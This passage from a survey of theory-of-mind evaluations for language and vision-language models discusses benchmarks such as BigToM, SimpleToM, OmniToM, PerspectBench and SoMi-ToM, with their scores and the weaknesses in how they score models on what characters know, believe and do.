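*ABACUS* (2026) adds to these conversations a paired check that ToM-SSI lacks. It asks two questions about the same person, who knows the information in one case but not in the other, and gives credit only if both answers are right. Kimi K3, running at its maximum reasoning effort, got 50% of information-access pairs and 52% of answerability pairs, where guessing each answer separately would get about 25%. It got 70% of belief pairs, and all six answers right in 35% of cases. These scores show that a strong 2026 model often fails to distinguish what a person knows from what they missed. The 35% doesn't mean that Kimi K3 is worse than GPT-5.5, because ALL is a different measure.

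Models still usually err by assuming that characters know more than they do. *AffToM* (2026), which tests judgements about characters' emotions, compares questions set before and after a piece of information is revealed. Models do worse on the earlier questions, where their most common mistake is to use information that the character has not yet learned.

### Writing out what everybody believes

Each question in these tests covers one fact. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) instead has models write out the beliefs of every character in a story. It uses 895 short stories from ToMBench, an earlier multiple-choice test, and splits the task into two stages.

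In the extraction stage, the model lists the facts of the story, then what each character believes about them, then what the characters believe about one another's beliefs. In the labelling stage, it receives a finished reference list and gives every statement seven labels. These include whether the statement is true, how the character came to believe it, and who has access to it. Access can be private to one character, shared within part of the group, or public.

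Extraction needs a score that penalizes both missing beliefs and invented ones. Precision, P, is the share of the model's statements that match something in the reference list. Recall, R, is the share of the reference list that the model's statements cover. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If 75% of a model's statements match the reference list but cover only half of it, the model's F1 is 2 × 0.75 × 0.5 / (0.75 + 0.5), or 60%. Different sentences can express the same belief, so GPT-5 does the matching.

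Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of nine models at extraction, with an F1 of 61.63%. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the best of ten at labelling, getting 85.95% of labels right. All nine models were better at listing the story's facts than its characters' beliefs about those facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 78% on facts and 53% on first-order beliefs, while Mistral Small scored 86% on facts and 42% on first-order beliefs. This fits Jung and colleagues' finding, since a model can copy the facts from the story but has to work out who knows them.

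Another possible cause of part of the drop is that models have to guess which beliefs the reference list includes. A story contains a limited number of facts, but a person who is present could be credited with any number of beliefs. Bawatneh and colleagues' prompt experiments suggest that this matters a lot. On 21 human-annotated stories, four models scored between 45% and 53% on extraction with the kind of prompt used in the main test, and between 65% and 70% with two worked examples and more detailed instructions. The examples showed the models what sort of list to write, and are unlikely to have improved their grasp of other minds that much.

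### Who has access to what?

Access was among the three hardest of the seven labels for every model, and the hardest for four of the ten. For another four, the hardest label was whether the story states a belief or leaves the reader to infer it. Models scored between 56% and 75% on access, compared with the 50% they would get by labelling everything "private". In the false-belief stories, where somebody always misses something, their access scores were between 39% and 72%.

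The best score on this label is misleading. Mistral Small scored 75% but recognized only 10% of the statements that were shared within part of a group. Missing them had little effect on its score because they make up less than 6% of the total. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized 78% of them but scored only 67% overall. Gemini's errors are arguably less serious for following a group in which only some people know something.

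A model could keep track of who knows what and still give a wrong access label because it misapplied the labelling rules. Under these rules, a belief can be private even if the event it concerns was public, so long as nobody else has reason to know that the character holds it. Worked examples helped here too, raising the four models' overall labelling accuracy on the 21 annotated stories from 81–89% to 91–94%.

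The reference answers add uncertainty because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the belief lists and labels for all 895 stories, and nobody separately audited them. People annotated only 21 other stories, three of each type, which the researchers used to choose the prompts, the model that would write the references and the model that would judge matches. Two experts independently wrote belief lists for these 21 stories, and 84% of the statements needed no correction when they compared their lists. For the labels, three annotators checked suggestions from another model, which may have increased their agreement.

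Claude's own belief lists had an F1 of 73% against the human annotations. Its access labels matched the annotators' 89% of the time, so a model that labelled access exactly as the annotators did might score only about 89% on the full test. The best score, 75%, is still well below that.

Bawatneh and colleagues also checked how much the extraction scores depend on which models produce the reference lists and judge the matches. Using reference lists from Mistral Large instead of Claude raised the scores by 2 to 7 points and put Gemma 3 27B ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Using Llama 3.3 70B as the judge instead of GPT-5 raised them by 14 to 19 points. GPT-5 was the better choice because it agreed with people's matching decisions 88% of the time, compared with 76% for Llama. Since the scores shift this much, an F1 of 61.63% means little on its own. But the order of the models was mostly stable, and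 the gap between facts and beliefs is too wide and consistent to depend on a few points.

Writing out beliefs and answering questions about them also proved to be rather different skills. Gemma ranked second of nine models at writing out beliefs but last, with 54%, on the original multiple-choice questions about the same stories. Other models answered the questions correctly but made mistakes in their lists of beliefs. In one story, Xiao Gang and Zhang Wei find a shirt in a box on a terrace. Zhang Wei leaves, and Xiao Gang moves the shirt to a drawer. Llama 3.3 70B answered all six questions correctly, including that Xiao Gang expects Zhang Wei to look in the box. But its list of Xiao Gang's beliefs said that Zhang Wei knows about the move. This contradicts its answer, because if Xiao Gang believed that, he would expect Zhang Wei to look in the drawer. The answers and the list came from separate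 prompts, so the list doesn't show how Llama reached its answers.

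## Can models get from a belief to the next action?

As the Maxi story showed, a person's next action depends on her goals and options as well as her beliefs. A model can correctly identify what she believes and still get her next action wrong. GPT-4o made a similar error on ToM-SSI's single-message task, where it nearly always identified what the target agent lacked but usually named the wrong person for that agent to approach.

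### Noor and the oat milk

*Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues, 2023) introduces BigToM, a test built from short stories about everyday situations. Each story follows the same causal template, in which somebody wants something, perceives an object in a certain state and forms a belief about it, and then an event changes the object. GPT-4 filled in the template 200 times, and the researchers combined the sentences from each version in 25 ways to make 5,000 items.

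In one story, a barista called Noor fills a jug with oat milk for a customer who asked for it, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. One further sentence states either that Noor sees the swap or that she doesn't. Everything else stays the same, so the two versions form a matched pair, one with a true belief and one with a false belief. BigToM asks three main kinds of question about such stories:

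- **Forward belief:** Does Noor believe the jug contains oat milk or almond milk? The model has to get from her percept to her belief.
- **Forward action:** What will Noor do? One option suits somebody who thinks the milk is unchanged, such as pouring it, and the other suits somebody who knows about the swap, such as fetching more oat milk. The model has to work out her belief on the way.
- **Backward belief:** The story leaves out whether Noor saw the swap and describes what she does next. If she pours the milk, she probably missed the swap and still believes it is oat milk.

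The forward-action question amounts to this sum over everything Noor might believe:

P(action | percept, desire) = Σ P(action | belief, desire) × P(belief | percept)

The formula printed in the paper omits the last factor, which weights each belief by how likely it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Noor misses the swap and has a 95% chance of believing the jug holds oat milk. She pours with probability 0.90 if she believes that and 0.05 if she believes it holds almond milk. The chance that she pours is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.05, or about 86%. If she sees the swap and has a 95% chance of believing the jug holds almond milk, the chance that she pours falls to about 9%. But if the customer had no preference, Noor would pour in either case, and the question would no longer test what she believes.

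A model that overlooks the swap will answer "oat milk" every time and look as though it understands false beliefs. Gandhi and colleagues therefore give credit for a false-belief story only if the model also answers its true-belief twin correctly. Guessing would achieve this 25% of the time. These are GPT-4's scores with no worked example and no statement of what Noor believed before the swap:

| GPT-4, 2023 (% right) | True belief | False belief | Both |
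|---|---|---|---|
| Forward belief | 99 | 98 | 97 |
| Forward action | 98 | 81 | 79 |
| Backward belief | 86 | 53 | 40 |

GPT-4 scored 18 points lower on action questions than on belief questions, but a little help recovered most of the difference. Adding a sentence that stated Noor's original belief raised its forward-action score from 79% to 90%. Showing it one answered example raised the score to 98%, even though the example asked about a belief rather than an action. The score with an example is also the fairer one to compare with people's, because they saw a demonstration before they started, and GPT-4 did about as well as they did. The four other models mostly predicted actions well when the person's belief was true and badly when it was false.

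People also found backward-belief questions hard, because an action often doesn't show what the character noticed. They answered correctly in 82% of true-belief stories and 72% of false-belief ones.

GPT-4 may have had an advantage because it wrote the stories and the actions it later had to choose between. Gandhi and colleagues defend this by arguing that a model must understand an everyday situation before anyone can test what it infers about the people in it. This defence works for measuring GPT-4 alone, but less well for comparing it with the other models.

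### Does Mary report the mould?

BigToM's stories state outright that Noor "sees" something or does not, and a model could use those words as a cue. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, removed them. In their best-known story, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to work out for itself that nobody can see into a sealed can. Three questions follow:

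1. Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? (No.)
2. Will she pay for the chips or report the mould? (Pay.)
3. Mary paid for the chips. Was that reasonable? (Yes.)

Gu and colleagues use the awareness question to test what they call explicit theory of mind, the ability to name a mental state. The behaviour and judgement questions test applied theory of mind, the ability to use that state to predict or evaluate what somebody does. Language models wrote 3,600 stories set in shops, hospitals, offices and elsewhere, and the researchers kept the 1,147 in which three human checkers approved every detail. Each question has two options, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

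The latest version of the paper covers 21 models, including several that reason at length before answering:

| SimpleToM (% right) | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 97.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 98.6 | 58.8 | 32.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
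| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

In at least 46% of the stories, GPT-4o answered that the person didn't know about the problem, then predicted that the person would act as if they did. When judging whether the person's action was reasonable, o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 scored above chance, but most models scored well below it, so they were making the same mistake repeatedly. They judged Mary's purchase by the mould, which she had no way of knowing about. In one group of stories, somebody recommends a health product while concealing a defect. Models were good at predicting that the customer would buy it, but they tended to call the purchase unreasonable.

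One objection is that "reasonable" is ambiguous, since paying for mouldy chips is a bad outcome even if the buyer didn't know about the mould. Gu and colleagues tried several other wordings on three models, including whether it was wrong of the person to act as they did, and no score rose above 30%. That answers most of the objection, but a few items remain doubtful. In one, William has an infected spider bite under his clothes, and a coworker who invites him to play volleyball expects him to accept enthusiastically. Claude called the coworker's expectation unreasonable because people may decline for many reasons, which is a fair point whether or not the coworker knows about the bite.

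A larger problem is that the right answers are the same in every story. The person is unaware, does what an unaware person would do, and is reasonable to do it. A model that always answered that the person is unaware would score 100% on awareness. Gu and colleagues used only false beliefs because a model can predict the action from the facts alone when the person's belief is true. This is a good reason to include false beliefs, but a test can also pair each one with a true belief, as BigToM does. Without such pairs, the awareness scores may overstate how well models can tell who knows what, and this may explain some of the gap between awareness and behaviour scores.

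People were much more consistent across the three questions, though Gu and colleagues tested them on 50 of the stories and collected only one answer per question.

### Does more reasoning help?

The reasoning models did better on average, but not reliably. The final version of o1 did much worse on behaviour than o1-preview, and setting it to reason harder raised its score only from 58.8% to 60.2%. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that across theory-of-mind tests, reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 mostly do no better than similar models that answer directly. The reasoning models made more errors when they reasoned for longer, and limiting the length of their reasoning improved their scores.

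An example from SimpleToM shows that a model can reason step by step and still overlook what a character knows. Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and her neighbour sees her carrying the box. When Gu and colleagues told GPT-4o to think step by step, it reasoned that the box contained a dangerous snake, so the neighbour would be concerned for safety and call animal control. It never considered whether he knew about the snake. When they also told it to think about what each person is aware of, it correctly predicted that he would offer to carry the box.

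In *Mind Your Theory*, Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024) divide theory-of-mind tasks into two steps. A reasoner must first decide whether the problem calls for thinking about somebody's mind, and how deeply, and then make the right inference. Because the awareness question mentions awareness, the model doesn't have to work out the first step itself, as it does with the behaviour question.

Gu and colleagues tested several kinds of help on three models. The reminder in the table below is the awareness question and the model's own answer to it, placed before the new question. The awareness hint is the instruction that worked in the snake example.

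| % right | No help | Think step by step | Reminder | Step by step with awareness hint | Hint and reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, behaviour | 49.5 | 62.8 | 82.8 | 87.4 | 93.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, behaviour | 58.2 | 57.2 | 89.5 | 87.5 | 94.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, behaviour | 67.0 | 77.2 | 96.9 | 92.7 | 96.9 |
| GPT-4o, judgement | 15.3 | 39.2 | 42.2 | 86.7 | 94.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, judgement | 10.0 | 35.2 | 25.8 | 79.9 | 90.7 |
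| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judgement | 24.9 | 39.4 | 84.1 | 77.8 | 96.5 |

Telling models in general terms to think helped much less than pointing them to what people know. *Constrained Reasoning Chains for Enhancing Theory-of-Mind in Large Language Models* (2024) applies the same idea to BigToM through a fixed procedure in which the model infers the percept, belief and desire before predicting the action.

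These gains are hard to interpret because no character in SimpleToM knows about the problem. A hint that made models assume that nobody knows would raise the scores just as much as one that made them consider what each person knows. This is a real risk, since Jung and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning led Claude 3 Sonnet to attribute false beliefs to characters who had seen everything.

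The newest model in the SimpleToM results is GPT-5, from August 2025. Later models are much better at questions about belief, as *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* shows for conversations. But GPT-5 already answered the awareness questions almost perfectly, so later models' better belief scores alone are little reason to expect them to predict behaviour better.

### Missing ability or unused ability?

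In October 2026, *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* set out two possible explanations for the gap. A model may lack some of the reasoning it needs to turn a recognized mental state into a prediction, or it may have the relevant knowledge but not apply it consistently when it answers in the usual way. A better prompt may be enough to fix the second problem, but the first requires a better model.

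The researchers ran SimpleToM on three fairly small open-weight models, with and without the reminder:

| % right | Awareness | Behaviour | Behaviour with reminder | Judgement | Judgement with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4 | 28.9 | 63.2 | 26.2 | 34.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.4 | 50.7 | 62.0 | 74.0 | 85.4 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 100.0 | 69.6 | 74.8 | 3.1 | 17.6 |

Llama scored nearly perfectly on one of the three questions and very low on the other two, so its 51.5% average only looks like guessing. The reminder more than doubled its behaviour score, which seems to favour the explanation that Llama had the ability but wasn't using it.

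However, the reminder makes the task easier because it states that Mary is unaware, so Llama can pick the option that fits. Without the reminder, the model has to infer that Mary's knowledge matters, determine what she knows and work out what follows. The 63.2% score is also not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

The researchers also gave the models answered questions from similar stories, either as examples in the prompt or for brief training before each new question. One example in the prompt raised Llama's behaviour score to 66.0%. But the right answer is always what an unaware person would do, so the example may have shown the model which kind of option to choose. Its judgement score fell from 26.2% to 14.0%, which would be odd if the example had taught it to take account of what people know. Training added little to the reminder, bringing the behaviour score to 69.7%. These gains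 show that a model can do better than its usual score suggests, but not that it already had everything it needed.

Persistent failure is not decisive either, because a different kind of help might have worked. The clearest example is Qwen on OpenToM, a test with longer stories. Training it on answered questions left its score at 40.5%, while putting the same answers in the prompt raised it to 60.4%.

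Examining a model's internal activity does not settle the question either. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) found that the internal activity of two 7-billion-parameter models contained information about what different characters believed. Both models still did noticeably worse on BigToM's false-belief stories than on its true-belief ones. This fits the idea that models have knowledge they don't use, but information that a researcher can read out of a model may play no part in its answers. The study therefore also altered that information to see whether the answers changed.

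A more informative experiment would reverse the reminder by telling the model that Mary *is* aware of the mould and asking what she will do. A model that combines her belief with her wish for edible chips should then predict that she will report it. A model that has learned to choose the unaware option would still predict that she will pay.

### How large is the gap?

The size of the gap probably depends on how researchers collect the answers. Gu and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 25.3% on behaviour and 23.4% on judgement in their study but 50.7% and 74.0% in the later one. Llama-3.1-8B's judgement score fell from 54.6% in Gu and colleagues' study to 26.2% in the later one. Gu and colleagues had the models reply with a letter, while the later study calculated the probability each model assigned to each answer and took the more probable one. This is a likely reason the scores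 differ, though the prompts differed too. Exact figures such as Llama's 70-point gap between awareness and behaviour therefore depend on the method as much as on the model.

The gap also shrank or reversed on other tests. On OpenToM, it ranged from 8.5 points to slightly below zero. On DynToM, which follows people through five scenes, Llama did 13.7 points worse on the applied questions, while Qwen did 7.3 points better.

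These comparisons are weak evidence about getting from a belief to an action, because they use different kinds of questions. In OpenToM, an explicit question is about a character's attitude to an event, and an applied one may be about how full a basket seems to him after somebody takes a scarf out of it. In DynToM, the applied questions are about how a mental state changes between scenes, and some of the explicit ones are about actions. Some scores are also too low to compare. GPT-oss got 16.6% and 11.7% on DynToM's two kinds of questions, where guessing gives about 14%. SimpleToM remains the best evidence for the gap because all three of its questions are about the same story. The three models in the later study are too small to show how wide the gap is in current leading systems.

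### Learning beliefs from what people did

The methods so far all involve prompting a language model to state a belief or reason about one. *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (Chen, Cova and colleagues, 2026) instead treats beliefs as hidden variables and learns them from behaviour. Its main data come from surveys of people caught up in wildfires, which record what people observed, what they did at each stage and whether they evacuated.

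The system tracks six yes-or-no beliefs, such as "my home is in danger". A language model converts each observation into numbers that the rest of the system can use. A trained component then estimates how likely each combination of beliefs is, given the latest observation and what the person believed before. It also learns which beliefs tend to strengthen or weaken each other, and these links make up the "graph". A second component predicts the action from the beliefs. In symbols, the probability of a whole sequence of beliefs and actions is

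P(actions, beliefs | observations) = Π P(a_t | b_t) × P(b_t | b_{t−1}, o_t)

Here o_t, b_t and a_t are the observation, beliefs and action at step t, and Π multiplies the terms for all the steps. During training, the system makes a second estimate of the beliefs that also uses the person's actual action. It scores better when those beliefs make the action likely and when the two estimates agree. So it learns to infer, from observations alone, the beliefs that would explain what people do next.

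With Llama-3-70B as its language model, the system correctly predicted 93.7% of intermediate actions and 92.9% of final decisions. Llama on its own got 31.0% and 68.9%. The 68.9% shows no predictive skill. Five of the six language models got exactly that score, and their scores on a second measure, which weights both outcomes equally, exactly match those of a model that always predicts the more common decision. The comparison is also uneven, because Chen and colleagues trained their system on people's actions but tested Llama without such training. FLARE, an earlier method that learns from labelled beliefs, is a stronger baseline and reached 77.6% on final decisions with the same language model.

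On SimpleToM, the system got up to 99.6% of actions right and improved on asking the language models directly by 18 to 49 points. But a system that learns from actions could reach that score by learning that the unaware action is always right. That shortcut doesn't work on BigToM if a test includes both halves of each pair. The improvements on BigToM were mostly smaller, and with Llama-3-70B the system scored one point lower than the language model alone.

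With DeepSeek-R1 on SimpleToM, the system sometimes predicted the correct action while getting the belief wrong. It got 99.6% of actions right but only 91.7% of beliefs, so this happened in at least 7.9% of stories. The wildfire results are more encouraging. The inferred beliefs matched people's own ratings better than those from rival methods on most of the six beliefs, although people gave the ratings after the fire, and their actions may have affected how they remembered their beliefs. When Chen and colleagues altered the inferred beliefs, the predicted actions changed systematically. This shows that the predictions depended on the beliefs, which separate questions about awareness and behaviour cannot establish.

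The formula has no term for desire, so the system has to learn from the data what people with certain beliefs usually do. This works as long as those people want much the same thing. Two neighbours may both believe that a fire threatens their homes, but one may leave to protect her family while the other stays to fight the fire. If their beliefs are otherwise the same, the system will make the same prediction for both.

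## Do images and video help models judge what others know?

One sentence in a written story can make clear whether Noor saw her coworker swap the milk, but with a picture, a model has to work this out from where people are standing and which way they are facing. An image could make that easier, because it shows a layout that takes many words to describe, or it could add another source of mistakes. ToM-SSI allows a direct comparison because its text and picture versions differ only in how they show the grid.

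### The same grid as text and as a picture

Ten of the 12 models tested on both versions of the single-message task (CMSC) did worse on the percept question with pictures than with text. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.0% with text to 14.2% with the picture, while Qwen2-VL 7B's rose from 35.8% to 84.5%. Bortoletto and colleagues conclude that most vision-language models do not benefit from the images.

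| CMSC, % right | Did she hear? Text | Did she hear? Picture | What does she still lack? Text | What does she still lack? Picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.0 | 14.2 | 98.8 | 35.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.2 | 16.5 | 100.0 | 91.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 71.8 | 30.2 | 100.0 | 99.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 65.5 | 23.0 | 100.0 | 98.8 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 35.8 | 84.5 | 17.0 | 16.0 |

Bortoletto and colleagues read GPT-4o's replies to find out what went wrong. The model often began by giving each agent coordinates, and it used different coordinate systems in different scenes. That should do no harm by itself, because two agents in neighbouring cells are neighbours whether the rows are counted from the top or the bottom. The errors arose because GPT-4o often put agents in the wrong cells even by its own numbering. It was more accurate when it reasoned in relative terms, such as one agent being to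 the right of another. Most of GPT-4o's drop in performance with the picture on this task therefore came from failing to locate the agents correctly.

The belief scores need more care because they don't fit the percept answers. Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o mini nearly always correctly identified what the target agent still lacked, but usually answered that she had not heard the message, even though what she lacks depends on what she heard. The models probably checked the grid to answer the percept question, but answered the belief question by assuming that the message had arrived, as it always does in this task.

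For the same reason, Qwen's gain may only mean that it became more likely to answer that people hear each other. If the picture had helped Qwen understand that the target agent heard the message, its later answers should have improved too. But its belief score stayed below the 25% expected from guessing, and its intention score fell from 1.8% to 0.8%.

### Finding things or taking another's view?

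On a grid, a model has to find the agents before it can judge who hears whom. In *Beyond Recognition*, Góral, Ziarko and colleagues (2025) separated these two difficulties with very simple pictures. They built 144 scenes, each with one Lego figure and one object, such as a dog or a chair. The object lay on one of four sides of the figure, the figure faced towards it or away from it, and the camera looked from the side or from above. They asked seven questions about each picture, in separate prompts. Three covered what was in the scene, two covered directions, and two covered the figure's point of view.

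All nine models counted the figures correctly at least 94% of the time. The direction and viewpoint questions were harder:

| % right | Guessing | GPT-4o | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the object north, south, east or west of the figure? | 34 | 98.6 | 95.8 | 89.9 | 97.2 |
| Which way does the figure face? | 29 | 72.9 | 64.6 | 55.6 | 46.5 |
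| Does the figure see the object? | 50 | 87.5 | 59.0 | 56.2 | 54.2 |
| Where is the object from the figure's point of view? | 32 | 59.0 | 39.6 | 35.1 | 37.5 |

Whether the figure sees the object follows from the first two rows. If the dog is to the west and the figure faces west, the figure sees the dog. Models were good at the first question and poor at the second, so Góral and colleagues tested whether the figure's orientation was the problem by stating in the prompt which way the figure faced. Scores barely rose. The models could already tell the object's compass direction, so most of them now had both facts and still did not combine them.

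That is good evidence that the trouble goes beyond perception. However, Góral and colleagues limited replies to 128 tokens, or roughly a hundred words, and did not ask for step-by-step reasoning. A model that could have combined the two facts by writing out its reasoning had little room to do so.

Some models hardly used the figure's orientation. GPT-4 Turbo answered "east" for 31 of 36 pictures that showed only the figure, for 27 of 36 when the compass letters were printed on the image, and for all eight pictures of a real person. Claude 3 Sonnet, by contrast, objected in 39 of the 144 scenes that a toy cannot really see, and those replies don't measure perspective taking. If all 39 were counted as errors, it was right in 56 of the other 105 scenes, about the rate expected from guessing.

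Góral and colleagues treat the last question in the table as a test of level 2 perspective taking, but it is a weak one. In every scene the object is in front of the figure or behind it, sometimes a little to one side, so the answer follows from whether the figure sees the object. Always answering "front" would score 50%, which is higher than eight of the nine models scored. The models' most common mistake was to place an object that was behind the figure at its left or right. GPT-4o's drop from 87.5% to 59.0% therefore shows that it did not connect two questions with almost the same answer. The drop is weaker evidence of whether GPT-4o can imagine a scene from the figure's viewpoint.

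### Good at intentions, poor at viewpoints

*Vision Language Models See What You Want but Not What You See* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces a more demanding level 2 test, PerspectBench. It adapts Jean Piaget's three-mountains task, in which a child sits in front of a model of three mountains and picks the photograph that shows what somebody sitting elsewhere can see. Four-year-olds typically pick their own view, and children manage the task reliably at seven or eight. PerspectBench has 241 items, with groups of cans in place of the mountains and a doll in place of the other person. In a companion test, IntentBench, models judge what somebody intends in each of 100 pictures of ambiguous social situations.

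All 37 models scored above chance on intentions, and GPT-4o came close to the human score. None scored above chance (about 29%) on viewpoints. Larger models were better at intentions but no better at viewpoints, and models' scores on the two tests were almost uncorrelated (0.03). The researchers rewrote any question that fewer than 80% of participants got right, which partly explains the high human scores but not why the models did worse than guessing.

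Gao and colleagues give the main reason to doubt that models understand what people want without understanding what people see. The IntentBench pictures resemble ordinary photographs, which are common in training data, while few photographs show a doll looking at an arrangement of cans. A model can infer from similar scenes that somebody running towards a bus with a raised arm wants to catch it, without considering what the runner can see or believes.

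This doubt is close to Gao and colleagues' own explanation. They distinguish two accounts of how people understand minds. In one, people apply general knowledge about how mental states and behaviour go together, and in the other, they simulate the other person's position, which for vision means mentally rotating the scene. The researchers suggest that general knowledge is often enough to infer intentions, but that level 2 perspective taking requires simulation, which current models lack. If so, a high score on IntentBench is not evidence that a model can infer what someone believes from what they perceive, and then predict their action from that belief, since it can answer without working out either the percept or the belief.

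They also argue that the models can make out the pictures but are "egocentric". A model that could not make out the pictures would score near chance, whereas these scored well below it, like children who keep choosing their own view. The argument is reasonable but incomplete. ToM-SSI shows that a model can also fall below chance because it misjudges where things are, or because a scoring program cannot find its answers. A count of how many wrong answers matched the camera's view would support the egocentric reading directly.

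### Turning the figure round

Prunty, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide this kind of evidence in *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models* by rotating the pictured person through a full circle. Each picture shows, from above, a person and a symbol on the floor that looks different from different sides, so the viewer may see a 6 where the person sees a 9. A model that reports only its own view should do well when the person faces the same way as the viewer and badly when the person faces the opposite way.

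| % right, by angle between the two views | 0–45° | 45–90° | 90–135° | 135–180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini: which symbol does the person see? | 82 | 51 | 21 | 7 |
| o4-mini: which symbol does the person see? | 45 | 28 | 32 | 57 |
| o4-mini: can the person see the symbol at all? | 99 | 81 | 83 | 98 |
| o3: which symbol is on the person's left (or right)? | 77 | 52 | 27 | 31 |

GPT-4o mini behaves as the egocentric account predicts, but the reasoning models o4-mini and o3 do not. Asked which symbol the person sees, both reasoning models did best when the views were nearly the same or nearly opposite, and worst in between. Prunty and colleagues think the models were applying a shortcut for people who face the viewer, such as swapping left and right or turning a 6 into a 9. This shortcut works at 180° but fails at 90°. People find larger angles harder and answer more slowly, but they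 still get most of them right.

The models had trouble telling which way the person faced in pictures drawn from above, so the researchers added an arrow. Even with the arrow, GPT-4o mini often could not tell the direction, so some of its errors may come from misreading the picture.

In a second experiment, Prunty and colleagues gave models the Director Task, which psychologists use with adults. A director stands on the far side of a grid of shelves and asks for an object, but some shelves have solid backs that block his view. If he asks for the smallest star and the smallest one is on a blocked shelf, the right choice is the smallest star he can see. Every grid was presented both as an image and as a layout in keyboard characters. Models were less accurate with images, as in ToM-SSI, but they had trouble with the same conditions in both formats. In one set of trials covering both formats,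 o3 was right 97% of the time when no hidden object competed with the right one and 37% when one did. Difficulty reading images cannot account for that drop, because the same weakness appears when the layout is in text.

### What do newer models do?

The models discussed so far date mostly from 2024 and 2025. In September and October 2026, Guo, Ren and colleagues gave ten current models, including GPT-5.5, GPT-6 and Grok 4.6, a simpler Director Task (*Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose*). A director faces the model across a table with three or four numbered blocks, and a partition hides the largest block from him. He says, "move the largest block", and the model has to state which block it will move. In some prompts, the model first has to list the blocks the director can see.

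The models mostly listed the right blocks. This is a level 1 question, and in a clean scene with one partition the newest models seem to handle it well. But answering it changed what many of them did next:

| % of replies | Right block, without the question | Right block, with the question | Hidden block, without the question | Hidden block, with the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.9 | 79.9 | 2.0 | 13.8 |
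| GPT-6 Sol | 91.1 | 46.8 | 6.5 | 52.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 90.8 | 6.4 | 3.6 | 91.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 36.0 | 7.9 | 37.3 | 78.3 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.3 | 87.9 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.6 | 51.4 | 24.9 | 41.8 |

When asked to list the blocks the director could see, GPT-5.6 Terra correctly left out the hidden block and then chose to move it in about 83% of its replies. Without that question, it chose the right block nine times in ten, which counts against the usual interpretation that it can identify what the director sees but cannot use that information.

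Guo and colleagues think that after answering the first question for the director, the model takes "Which number will you move?" as a request for its own view. They compare this to surveys in which people who have just rated their relationship leave it out when rating their life as a whole, because they have already covered it. Several checks support this explanation. Asking first how many blocks were on the table had little effect on the GPT models. The models chose the hidden block much less often when the second question was changed to which block the director *wants* moved. In 318 of the 334 replies where Qwen chose the hidden block after answering for the director, its written reasoning noted that the director could not see that block. When the prompt stated that the director did not know about the hidden block and was not referring to it, fewer than 1% of replies combined a correct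 list with the wrong move.

The effect did not appear in Grok 4.6, and GPT-6 Astra, which the researchers tested only with the question, chose the hidden block twice in 800 replies. The question can also help. Guo and colleagues cite an earlier version of the task in which asking what the director could see raised correct moves from 12.0% to 59.3%, averaged over nine models. For ToM-SSI, these results are a reason to ask each question in a separate prompt, so that one question doesn't distort the answer to the next.

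Comparing these scores with o3's 37% would exaggerate the progress, because a table with four blocks is much easier than a full set of shelves. The scores also don't show whether current models have improved at level 2.

### Household videos and Minecraft

To judge what someone knows from a video, a model has to track everything that person has witnessed so far, which a single picture does not require. Two tests from 2024, MMToM-QA and MuMA-ToM, combine household video with text. MMToM-QA covers one person's behaviour. MuMA-ToM shows two agents interacting and includes questions about their social intentions and what each believes about the other's mental state. Some of the highest scores on both tests come from systems in which a program does part of the inference.

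In *SoMi-ToM*, Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) object that such tests show events from only one perspective and question the model only about simple relationships. In their own test, three agents, each run by a vision-language model, have to work together in the video game Minecraft to make something, such as two boats. In 15 of the 35 games, one of them secretly tries to delay the others. The game reports the result of an action only to the agent who took it. If Jack announces that he will collect three logs but finds only two, the others know only what he announced until he tells them the result.

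In the first-person part, the model takes the place of one agent partway through the game. It receives the conversation so far, that agent's feedback from the game and recent screenshots, and must choose which materials somebody now has. In the third-person part, it receives a subtitled video of the whole game and answers questions about what the group was trying to make and who did what. All questions have three options, so random guessing would average 33% accuracy.

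| % right | People | Average of models | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person: own materials | 91.9 | 54.6 | 70.3 |
| First person: another agent's materials | 89.0 | 47.6 | 55.1 |
| First person: all questions | 90.0 | 49.9 | 59.5 |
| Third person: all questions | 93.3 | 66.9 | 82.9 |

In the first-person part, the models trail people by 40.1 points on average, even when told to reason step by step. In the third-person part, the average gap is 26.4 points, much of it due to two small models with 7 billion parameters. Without them, the gap is about 17 points, and GPT-4o, reasoning step by step, is only 10 points behind people. All the systems in the study predate the current generation by well over a year.

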